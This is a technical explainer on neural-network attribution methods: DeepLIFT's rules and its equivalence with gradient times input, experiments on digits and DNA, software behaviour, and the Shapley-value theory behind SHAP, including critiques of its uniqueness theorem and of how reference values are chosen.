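DeepLIFT normally explains the logit, because completeness distorts scores for probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid that converts the logit x1 + x2 into a probability. Both inputs have a reference of 0, which gives a probability of 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is almost 1, and x1 receives the whole rise of 0.5. At (100, 100) the probability is again almost 1, so the inputs split the same rise, 0.25 each. The score of x1 has halved even though its value has doubled. For the logit, x1 receives 50 in the first case and each input receives 100 in the second.

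With a softmax over several classes, the logit brings a different problem. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a feature can have a large score for a class and no influence on the classification. DeepLIFT corrects this by subtracting a feature's average contribution over all n classes:

C′(x, c) = C(x, c) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(x, cⱼ).

A feature that contributes 3 to each of three logits then has a score of 0 for every class, and one that contributes 4, 1 and 1 has scores of 2, −1 and −1.

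### When DeepLIFT is gradient times input

In a ReLU network, the basic version of LRP equals gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved that basic LRP also equals DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule when the network has no biases, the reference is zero and every nonlinearity returns 0 for an input of 0. ReLU meets the last condition, so in a ReLU network without biases, DeepLIFT with Rescale and a zero reference equals gradient times input.

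The equivalence holds because, without biases, an input of zeros makes every unit zero, so the Rescale multiplier of a ReLU is ReLU(z)/z. This is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as the derivative. Koenen and Wright state the equivalence without the condition on biases, but the saturated network shows that the condition is necessary. Its only nonlinearity is a ReLU and its reference is zero, but because it has a bias of 1, gradient times input gives (0, 0) and Rescale gives (0.5, 0.5).

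Integrated gradients gives the same attributions as the other two methods under the same conditions. Scaling the input of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive factor scales every activation by that factor and switches no ReLU on or off, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. For the two-unit network used above to explain guided backpropagation, at (2, 1) with c = 5, all three methods give (−8, 6), which adds up to the output of −2, while guided backpropagation gave (1, 1).

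Rescale can therefore improve on gradient times input only when the network has biases or the reference is not zero. Both of the failures it repairs, saturation and the threshold, come from networks with biases. When the biases are small and the reference is zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale are nearly the same calculation, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. The equivalence does not extend to RevealCancel, which gives (1.5, 1.5) instead of (0, 3) for the minimum network even though that network has no biases.

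### Turning one digit into another

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a convolutional network that classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. They tried to change an image's class by erasing pixels, for example turning an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target class from its score for the original class. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the network's log-odds moved from the original class towards the target. They did this for 1,000 images of the original digit.

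DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the log-odds the most. Using Rescale instead on various layers made the results worse, so its advantage came more from RevealCancel than from comparison with a reference. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and using 10 steps along the line instead of 5 made little difference. Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation and thresholds rarely cause problems on these images.

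Guided backpropagation did poorly, and the DeepLIFT paper suggests this is because it discards negative gradients. The test depends on the difference between the maps for two classes, and guided backpropagation produces nearly identical maps for both.

An erased pixel takes the value 0, which is also the reference. This suits any method that measures contributions from zero, including integrated gradients and gradient times input, so it cannot explain why RevealCancel beat them. The test only erases pixels, so it does not measure whether the scores would identify where to add a stroke.

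### Finding motifs in simulated DNA

The second experiment used DNA, where proteins that regulate genes bind to short patterns called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only the GATA1 motif, a quarter only the TAL1 motif and a quarter neither. A network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether a sequence had both motifs, whether it had the GATA1 motif and whether it had the TAL1 motif.

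The network received each letter as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The reference contained the letters' background frequencies, (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), at every position. All the methods compared used this reference, including gradient times input and a version of guided backpropagation that multiplied the map by the input's difference from the reference. For each test sequence, the researchers found the five stretches that best matched each motif and compared the strength of each match with the total score each method gave that stretch.

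Guided backpropagation gave TAL1 motifs positive scores on the GATA1 task, where they are irrelevant. On the task that required both motifs, it scored a TAL1 motif the same whether or not a GATA1 motif was present. Both guided backpropagation and gradient times input showed the threshold problem. Their scores jumped once a match reached a certain strength and hardly rose after that, so some weak matches received very high scores.

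Integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT with Rescale made a different error. On the task that required both motifs, they sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less, even in sequences that contained both motifs. An output that depends on two motifs together resembles the minimum of two inputs, and these methods credit only one of the inputs to a minimum. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer removed the error.

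The best results came from using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer and Rescale on the convolutional layers. Using RevealCancel on every layer gave noisier results. Shrikumar and colleagues think the convolutional units act as motif detectors, so the input to a unit that doesn't fire is probably noise. In one sequence, the letters CAGTTG had arisen by chance and weakly resembled the TAL1 pattern CAGATG.

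In a simulation, we know which motifs are in the data, but not which ones the network has learned, and a faithful method would miss a motif that the network had failed to learn. *inMOTIFin* (2025), a program for simulating regulatory DNA, includes a more direct check on a network of the same kind. It inserts GATA and TAL motifs into 1,000 background sequences and measures how much each output unit's activation changes. This shows what the network responds to without relying on attributions.

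*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes a problem with coding each letter as four numbers. At each position, one of the four inputs is 1 and the other three are 0, so adding a constant to all four weights and subtracting it from the bias leaves every prediction unchanged. But it changes the DeepLIFT scores when the reference is all zeros, because the network's response to four zeros, an input that never occurs in real data, shifts with the constant. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues solved this by subtracting the average of the four weights from each weight. A reference whose values add up to 1 at each position, such as background frequencies or another DNA sequence, also avoids the problem, as long as the scores for the four letters are added together.

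### What current software computes

Most current software does not run the mixed rules that did best in 2017. Captum's *DeepLift*, part of an attribution library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, supports only Rescale and leaves RevealCancel for later releases. Its default reference is zero. The R package innsight offers both rules and uses Rescale by default. It also leaves out the last activation by default, to explain the logit. Shrikumar and colleagues' own DeepLIFT code has a genomics setting that applies RevealCancel to the fully connected layers and Rescale to the convolutional ones, but that code has not changed for about four years, according to ecosyste.ms' *DeepLIFT* page. Results for RevealCancel are therefore weak evidence about the scores a typical installation produces.

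The definitions also leave gaps that each program has to fill, such as how to handle products. Ancona and colleagues observed that their version of DeepLIFT loses completeness on the function ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2). At (2, 2), with a reference of zeros, the output is 1 × 2 = 2, but using the ordinary derivative of the product gives each input a score of 2, for a total of 4. The 2016 paper already had a rule that solves this, in which each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. Under this rule each input scores 1, and the total matches the output. Captum's 2026 source code includes the rule and extends it to matrix products.

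Max-pooling needs a separate rule because the largest value can be in different places in the two runs. If a pool covers two units that change from (4, 0) at the reference to (1, 3), its output falls from 4 to 3. The 2016 rule assigns this change of −1 to the second unit, whose value rose, while Captum assigns it to the first, whose value fell. Koenen and Wright let users treat the layer as average pooling during the backward pass.

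These choices make the scores depend on how a programmer writes the model. Captum splits the output of PyTorch's built-in minimum function evenly between its inputs, which gives (1.5, 1.5) at (5, 3). The Rescale rule gives (0, 3) when the same function is written as i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2). Sundararajan and colleagues objected to DeepLIFT because it breaks one of their axioms, which requires the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function.

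Software can also apply the rules wrongly without any visible sign. Many programs keep a list of nonlinear layers and treat every other layer as linear. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, from the DNA-model toolkit tangermeme, demonstrates the problem on a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds. One custom nonlinear layer was missing from the list, so the sum of the scores missed the true difference in output by 0.66 to 1.40, when the error should have been around a ten-millionth. The resulting picture still highlighted a weak motif, GATAA, where the tester had inserted it, but the motif disappeared after the tester added the layer to the list.

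A reader who knew where the motif was would have mistaken the faulty picture for a correct one. Completeness provides a check that does not depend on how the picture looks. The tested version of Captum gave no warning, although it can report the completeness error on request. Tangermeme warns by default when the error exceeds 0.001, according to its *deep lift shap* documentation.

### Recent tests on genomic models

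DeepLIFT is still widely used in genomics, usually with several references for each sequence. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* applies Rescale with shuffled copies of the sequence as references and averages the scores, which is close to Deep SHAP. The shuffling preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs but breaks up the motifs. With a single shuffled copy, every position where the copy matches the original scores exactly zero, and averaging over more copies removes these gaps. Researchers then often pass the scores to TF-MoDISco, a program that groups recurring high-scoring stretches into motifs (*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, 2026).

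Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested DeepLIFT and four other methods on three large genomic models, which predicted the binding sites of five proteins. One of the other methods was in-silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter of the input sequence at a time and records the effect on the output. The tests matter because few researchers compare methods. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that 86% used only one method.

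Zhou and colleagues compared the 20 highest-scoring positions that each pair of methods chose. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed most, with an average overlap of 0.494, and the researchers conclude that methods agree on fewer than half of the most important positions. But their measure divides the number of shared positions by the number of distinct positions in the two lists combined, so 0.494 means that about 13 of the 20 positions in each list were the same. Such substantial agreement is expected because the two methods are closely related, so it is weak evidence that either is right.

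DeepLIFT did less well in a removal test. For the protein CTCF, on one of the models, Zhou and colleagues replaced positions with a neutral symbol, starting with the highest-scoring. The predicted probability fell fastest with scores from in-silico mutagenesis and slowest with scores from DeepLIFT and one other method. In-silico mutagenesis has an advantage in this test because it directly measures the effects of replacing letters, but integrated gradients, which lacks that advantage, also did better than DeepLIFT.

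Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the highest-scoring stretch coincided with the known binding site. For CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, the median overlap was above one half for every method. For SP1 and TBP, which bind in regions rich in particular letters, every method gave an overlap close to zero for nearly every sequence. They count this as a failure of the explanations, which they think reflect the overall mix of letters instead of the motif. Because all five methods gave the same result, the model is at least as likely to be the cause. If a network predicts binding from the mix of letters, a faithful attribution would be spread across the sequence, with no peak at the binding site.

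*SeqMaestro* (2026) tested whether DeepLIFT's output can serve as a theory of what the network learned. It converted DeepLIFT explanations of a convolutional network into ten-feature linear models, which predicted less accurately than the ten-feature models the SeqMaestro system built. Some of that gap may come from the conversion, because DeepLIFT scores describe one sequence at a time and a linear model applies the same ten weights to every sequence.

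## The Shapley value and the argument that SHAP is the only fair attribution

The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the individual features can be added, whereas DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule averages over the orders of two groups. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members, and SHAP applies it to a model's predictions. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued that SHAP is the only attribution of its general form with all three properties that a good explanation needs.

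### Players, coalitions and orders

A cooperative game has n players and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, or subset of the players. In a business, v(S) might be the profit that the members of S would make without the others. In a prediction, the players are the input features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Game theorists set the value of the empty coalition to 0, so for a model the amount to divide among the features is the prediction minus the output with no features present.

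A player's contribution to a coalition is the amount by which the value rises when the player joins. The Shapley value of player i is a weighted average of these contributions,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S.

The factorials in the formula count the orders in which players can arrive. If the players arrive one at a time, there are n! possible orders, and in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them exactly the members of S arrive before i. The formula therefore gives the average amount that i adds on arrival when every order is equally likely. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes this average as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature,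 so software usually has to estimate the average.

### Fever and cough

Lundberg and Lee illustrate the calculation with a model that gives a patient a sickness score. The score is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 with both. For a patient who has both, the symptoms can be added in two orders, fever first or cough first.

| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
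| Fever, then cough | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The formula gives the same result. Fever can join the empty coalition, with weight 0!·1!/2! = ½, or the coalition containing only cough, with weight 1!·0!/2! = ½. Fever's Shapley value is ½ × 5 + ½ × (−3) = 1. The two scores add up to the model's output of 2.

### The argument of 2017

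Lundberg and Lee's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a prediction should be additive. It should have the form g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent.
2. It should satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency.
3. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three.
4. Every other additive method therefore violates local accuracy or consistency.

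The conclusion applies to many methods because the additive form is common. Lundberg and Lee show that this form covers DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, three earlier uses of the Shapley value, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

Local accuracy, which game theorists call efficiency, is completeness with φ₀ as the output when no features are present. Missingness gives a score of 0 to any feature that is absent from the input being explained, so it matters only for inputs with missing parts. Consistency requires that if a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in model B as in model A, its score must not be lower in B.

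Shapley's own axioms were slightly different. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists them as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. His efficiency axiom also gives nothing to players who never add anything. Symmetry means that renaming the players doesn't change their scores. Linearity means that a player's score in the sum of two games is the sum of their scores in each.

These axioms allow only one division. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this with unanimity games, in which a group produces a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Players outside the group add nothing, so they receive 0. The members are interchangeable, so they share the amount equally. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity fixes the scores in every game. The sickness model is the sum of three such games,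 which produce 5 if fever is present, 5 if cough is present, and −8 if both are. Fever receives all of the 5 from the first game and half of the −8 from the third, so its score is 5 − 4 = 1.

Consistency comes from Young's *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), where it is called monotonicity. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient, symmetric and monotonic division, without assuming linearity or that players who add nothing receive nothing. The 2017 theorem is adapted from this result.

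### The missing symmetry condition

Lundberg and Lee listed all three of Young's conditions in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). In 2017 they dropped symmetry, on the grounds that consistency implies it. Consistency does not imply symmetry, so the theorem is false as they stated it.

A single fixed order shows this. If fever always comes first, the scores for the sickness model are 5 for fever and −3 for cough. They add up to 2, so local accuracy holds, and no feature is missing. Consistency also holds because each score is the feature's contribution to one particular coalition, so it can't fall when the feature's contributions to all coalitions rise or stay the same. In his comment *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, Aaron Fisher proves that any weighted average of the scores from different orders also satisfies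 these properties. van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a similar counterexample and proves a corrected theorem, which requires symmetry among the features that are present.

The repair is easy to accept for the sickness model because the model uses the two symptoms in the same way, so nothing in it could justify scores of 5 and −3. Fisher objects that features often arrive in a natural order. Doctors usually examine an arm before they X-ray it, and they learn much more from the examination than they would if they did it after the X-ray.

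Fisher also imagines an analyst who estimates the risk that a health worker has COVID-19. The estimate rises from 10% to 98% once the analyst learns that the worker has no cough, a fever and a positive swab. The fever adds 10 percentage points if the analyst learns of it before the swab result, but 3 to 5 points afterwards. The Shapley value averages the fever's contribution over all six orders in which the analyst could learn the three facts, which gives about 7 points. If the analyst always learns the swab result last, the fever's score is 10.

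Fisher still considers equal weights a reasonable default for debugging a model. This seems right for a network that receives all its inputs at once, because the order in which a clinic collects the data doesn't affect what the network computes. The choice of weights matters more when we want to know how useful a test is in practice.

### What consistency rules out

The best argument for consistency is an example of a method that lacks it. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small decision trees that predict disease risk from two symptoms, whose four combinations are equally common.

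| | Neither | Fever only | Cough only | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 25 |

The models' outputs differ only in that a cough adds 10 in Model B. Saabas's older method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split. Model A splits on fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the average rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and from 40 to 80 at the cough split, so cough receives 40. Model B splits on cough first, where the average rises from 25 to 50, so cough receives only 25 even though it has a larger effect in Model B.

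If the value function averages over the absent symptoms, the Shapley value gives each symptom 30 in Model A. In Model B it gives cough 35 and leaves fever at 30.

Lundberg and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the Saabas method's use of a single order. More precisely, it arises because the order differs between the two trees. If fever came first in both, cough's score would rise from 40 to 45. The example is good evidence against the Saabas method, but it does not show that only the Shapley value avoids the problem.

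### One theorem, many Shapley values

Consistency compares contributions to coalitions, so it applies only after someone has chosen a value function, which sets what each coalition is worth. The theorem then determines how to divide the total. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that the result holds for a given way of mapping present and absent features to model inputs.

This choice can reverse the sign of a score, even for the same model and patient. In the sickness model, a symptom missing from the coalition meant that the patient did not have it. Suppose instead it means that nobody knows whether the patient has it, and that all four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The empty coalition is then worth the average output, 3. Knowing that the patient has one symptom gives an average of 3.5, and knowing that they have both gives 2. Fever adds 0.5 if it comes first and −1.5 if it comes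 second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, −0.5. Cough's is also −0.5, whereas both values were positive before.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several value functions in use and conclude that the uniqueness theorem is "meaningless" for attribution because these functions give different results. They add that the axioms constrain the value function, not the model. A feature that the model ignores can still change a coalition's value, for example when it is correlated with a feature the model uses. They instead fix a single reference input and prove a uniqueness result about the model itself.

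"Meaningless" is too strong, because every attribution method depends on some such choice, as Sarpong and Commey argue, and a user who accepts a value function and the four properties has no further decision to make. But the theorem cannot show that SHAP is more faithful than a method that answers a different question. SHAP is "the only fair attribution" only in the sense that it is the only fair division of a particular set of coalition values.

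### What additive scores hide

The first premise excludes how the symptoms interact in the sickness model. Scores of 1 and 1 would be equally correct for a model that adds one point per symptom. Used as a model, the additive explanation predicts 1 for a patient with only a fever, but the real model returns 5. Local accuracy allows this mismatch because it requires the explanation to match the model only at the input being explained.

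*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general case, in which a model multiplies together independent features that each average 0. If any feature is absent, the expected output is 0, so the Shapley value divides the output equally among the features whatever their sizes. For x1·x2 at (100, 0.1), each feature receives 5.

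Kumar and colleagues compare this with a linear model, where Shapley values work well. For 10·x1 + x2 at (1, 1), again with averages of 0, the scores are 10 and 1. Without the linearity axiom, a rule could give 0 to features that add nothing and equal shares to all the others, here 5.5 each. They argue that the Shapley value is as uninformative about the product as this rule is about the linear model. A defender can answer that a product should be split equally because the output needs every factor. That is a good argument that the split is fair, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the factors combine.

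People may also want an explanation that does something other than divide up credit. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. When all three conditions hold, Lipton thinks the temperature is the better explanation, because the wings would still have grown if one of the mutations had been missing. If the output is 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, the Shapley value gives the temperature ⅔ and each mutation ⅙. These scores rank the temperature well ahead, but they don't show that one mutation can replace the other while nothing can replace the temperature.

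### Interaction values

One reply to the objection about interactions is to report them separately. Lundberg and colleagues adapted an index from game theory to produce a matrix of scores, with one entry for each pair of features. The joint effect of features i and j, given that the features in S are already present, is

∇ᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

The method averages this over coalitions, with weights like those in the Shapley formula, and splits the result equally between the entries for (i, j) and (j, i). Each feature's main effect is its Shapley value minus its interactions.

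For fever and cough, the only coalition that contains neither symptom is the empty one, so the joint effect is 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8.

| | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 5 | −4 |
| Cough | −4 | 5 |

Each row adds up to the symptom's Shapley value of 1, and the whole matrix adds up to 2. The matrix shows that each symptom alone raises the score by 5, but that together they largely cancel. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports that these values have uniqueness guarantees similar to those of SHAP.

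Interactions can involve more than two features. Suppose a model returns 12 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Each feature's Shapley value is 4. Under the formula for interaction values, each of the six entries for pairs is 3, which leaves every feature with a main effect of 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. Yet no feature has any effect alone, and no pair has any effect without the third feature. The matrix still adds up to 12, but its entries can't be read as simply as they could for two symptoms.

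Listing interactions of every size would remove this problem but make the explanation harder to read. In a comparison on patient data, *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) found that one such method took 30 minutes and returned 2,516 coefficients for a prediction, many of them redundant or inconclusive. Ordinary SHAP took less than a second, but its high score for a patient's age mixed the effect of age alone with the effects of its interactions with diabetes and hypertension. The paper's method, iSHAP, keeps the explanation short by grouping interacting features and giving each group one score.

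### What the user studies measured

Lundberg and Lee also appealed to human judgement, assuming that a good explanation should match those given by people who understand the model. They recruited participants online. In one study, 30 people divided the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. In another, 52 people divided $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and were paid according to the highest score.

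The Shapley value gives the three men $3, $2 and $0, which is the average amount each adds across all orders of arrival. The first man adds $5 if he arrives before the second and $1 if he arrives after. The second adds $4 if he arrives before the first and nothing if he arrives after. The third never adds anything. A rule that credits only the largest input would give the first man everything. Lundberg and Lee found that people's most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

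In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the tree for Model A and asked them to divide the rise in risk from 20 to 80 between fever and cough. The most common answer was to divide it equally, as SHAP does. Fewer people gave more to fever, the first split in the tree, and even fewer gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

These studies are better evidence than agreement with a plausible-looking picture, because the participants knew everything about the models they were explaining. But since nobody had to find out what a model computes, the studies only test how people divide credit, and the prize-money question was explicitly about fair sharing. The results support the claim that many people find Shapley's division fair, at least with two or three players. They provide no evidence that SHAP scores for an image classifier reflect what the network does with its pixels.

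Kumar and colleagues cite a survey of data scientists in which many misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. Agreement on small examples therefore doesn't mean that people understand SHAP when they use it at work.

In their one experiment on a neural network, Lundberg and Lee used the digit-erasing test from the DeepLIFT paper to turn an 8 into a 3. They found that methods closer to the Shapley value changed the network's log-odds more. This comes nearer to testing faithfulness, but it covered only 20 images and one kind of change.

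## What it means for a feature to be absent

The Shapley formula needs an output for every coalition, but a neural network cannot run with inputs missing, so each absent feature needs a stand-in value. The reference in DeepLIFT and integrated gradients serves the same purpose.

### Filling in the missing values

The simplest choice is one fixed reference x′. If x_S stands for the values of the present features, the value function is

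v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest),

so every absent feature takes its value from x′. A user can also choose a set of references, compute the scores against each one and average them. When that set is the data, this amounts to using the interventional value function,

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where X is an example drawn at random. Here the stand-in values do not depend on the present features. In the conditional value function they do:

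v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The conditional function averages only over examples that match the input on the features in S. Sarpong and Commey point out that it equals the interventional function when the features are independent. Some papers call interventional scores "marginal" or "off-manifold" and conditional scores "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the part of the input space where real examples lie.

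A network with one ReLU, y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), shows the differences. Suppose the data contain only the examples (0, 0) and (2, 2), in equal numbers, and the prediction to explain is the network's output of 2 at (2, 2).

| Source of the absent values | Neither present | Only x1 present | Both present | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A matching example (conditional) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
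| A random example (interventional) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| A separate random example for each feature | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| The average example, (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A reference of zeros | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

When only x1 is present, any example with x1 = 2 must also have x2 = 2, so the conditional value is 2. The interventional value takes x2 from a random example, which has x2 = 0 half the time. The network then receives (2, 0), which never occurs in the data, and returns 0. The other half of the time it receives (2, 2) and returns 2, so the interventional value is the average, 1.

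Drawing each absent feature from a separate example also breaks the links among the absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi use a product of two features to show that this changes the scores. Analysts in the study *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) rated this version the clearest, although it makes unrealistic inputs more common. Their rating is evidence of how easy the scores are to understand, not of how faithful they are.

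### From SHAP's definition to its usual computation

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional value function. Because it is hard to compute, they offer two optional assumptions that simplify it:

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] ≈ E[f(x_S, X_rest)] ≈ f(x_S, E[X_rest]).

The first step assumes that the features are independent, which turns the conditional value function into the interventional one. The second also assumes that the model is linear, so the average output equals the output at the average input, and a single reference made of the features' means is enough. Lundberg and Lee use this form to connect SHAP with DeepLIFT, whose reference they interpret as the average input.

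Neither assumption holds for the ReLU network above, because x2 always equals x1 and the ReLU bends between the two examples. Each feature's score is 0.5 under the first form and 1 under the last.

Most SHAP scores today use the interventional value function. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls it the most common one. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also reports that it is widely used, but describes it as a simplified version of the conditional value function. Researchers disagree about whether it is only a convenient approximation or a better definition.

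### Black pixels

With a single reference, any feature that has its reference value scores zero. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both multiply by the difference between the feature and its reference, which is zero. In the Shapley formula, adding such a feature to a coalition leaves the network's input unchanged, so the feature contributes nothing. With a black reference, every black pixel scores zero, even if the model's output depends on it.

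In an image of two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, the network ReLU(x1 − x2) detects a white pixel next to a black one. At (1, 0) the output is 1. With a black reference, all three methods give the attribution (1, 0), which credits only the white pixel. With a white reference, they give (0, 1), which credits only the black one. The output depends on the contrast between the two pixels, which neither attribution shows. Averaging the attributions over the two references gives (0.5, 0.5).

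*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same effect in a photograph of a killer whale, where integrated gradients does not highlight the animal's black parts. The article also describes a hypothetical network that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the reference is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the high predicted risk, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

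Giving zero credit to a feature that matches the reference can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. If the reference has the applicant's own age, age scores zero, and all the credit goes to things the applicant can change, such as finishing high school.

### Choosing a reference

For images, the 2020 article compares several alternatives to a black reference:

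- The most distant valid image differs from the input at every pixel, but it contains a lot of information about the original.
- A blurred copy is closer to the idea of missing information, but pixels that resemble their neighbours tend to get low scores.
- Random noise has the black-pixel problem wherever a noise pixel happens to match the image. Averaging over many noise images reduces it.
- Averaging over training images also reduces the problem, but needs more samples before the scores settle.

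The article does not name a best reference. In its removal tests, the blurred reference did especially well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. This suggests that a reference's score depends partly on whether it is based on the same definition of absence as the test.

For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend a reference of zeros, because the background of these images is black. Only the strokes can then receive nonzero scores. The gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 are black too, so they score zero even if the network depends on them.

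For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results both with the background frequencies of the four letters and with an average over shuffled copies of the sequence. The scores measure different things depending on which reference is used. Suppose a network predicts binding only from the overall mix of letters. Shuffling does not change the mix, so the network's output is the same for the shuffled copies as for the original, and the scores add up to zero. With background frequencies as the reference, an unusual mix of letters would receive credit. The DeepLIFT paper leaves open how to compute a good reference from data.

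### A copied feature

The choice between interventional and conditional scores matters most when features carry the same information. Suppose a model returns f = x1, and a second feature, x2, always equals x1. Both have a mean of 0, and both equal 1 in the input being explained.

| | Neither present | Only x1 | Only x2 | Both present | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
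| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The rows differ only when x2 is present alone. The interventional value function then gives x1 random values, which average 0. The conditional one sets x1 to 1, because x1 must be 1 whenever x2 is 1. The conditional scores therefore give half the credit to x2, which the model doesn't use.

This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven still received nonzero conditional scores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that only interventional scores guarantee a zero for a feature that never changes the prediction.

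Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional scores are correct because the inputs cause the output inside the computer. To measure the effect of one input, we should therefore set it to a value and leave the others as they usually are. Looking only at examples where x2 is 1 also changes which values of x1 are common, so it mixes the effects of the two. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world, because it concerns only the numbers that enter the program. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was the right definition, and that attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates are mistaken.

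Their experiments add little to this argument. They tested both kinds of score on linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its mean. That product is the interventional score for a linear model, so the interventional estimates could differ from the assumed true contributions only through sampling error.

### Unrealistic inputs

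The main objection to interventional scores is that they depend on how the network responds to inputs it was never meant to handle. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a handwritten digit in which pixels from other digits replace the absent ones. The resulting images don't look like digits. Training does not constrain how the network behaves on such images, so the scores may reflect arbitrary behaviour.

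The copied feature shows how large the effect can be. Because x1 and x2 are always equal in real data, the model 101·x1 − 100·x2 gives the same output as f = x1 on every real example. Its interventional scores are (101, −100), while its conditional scores are still (0.5, 0.5). Frye and colleagues point out more generally that a model can take many forms that agree on all real data but have different interventional scores. Janzing and colleagues' argument implies that these scores should differ. If a fault in the data pipeline stopped x2 from copying x1, this model would fail badly, and scores of 101 and −100 would have been a useful warning.

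In one experiment, the unrealistic inputs distorted the explanations. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five features followed the opposite value, making those points outliers. A standard detector found every outlier. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Far fewer of the conditional explanations were wrong.

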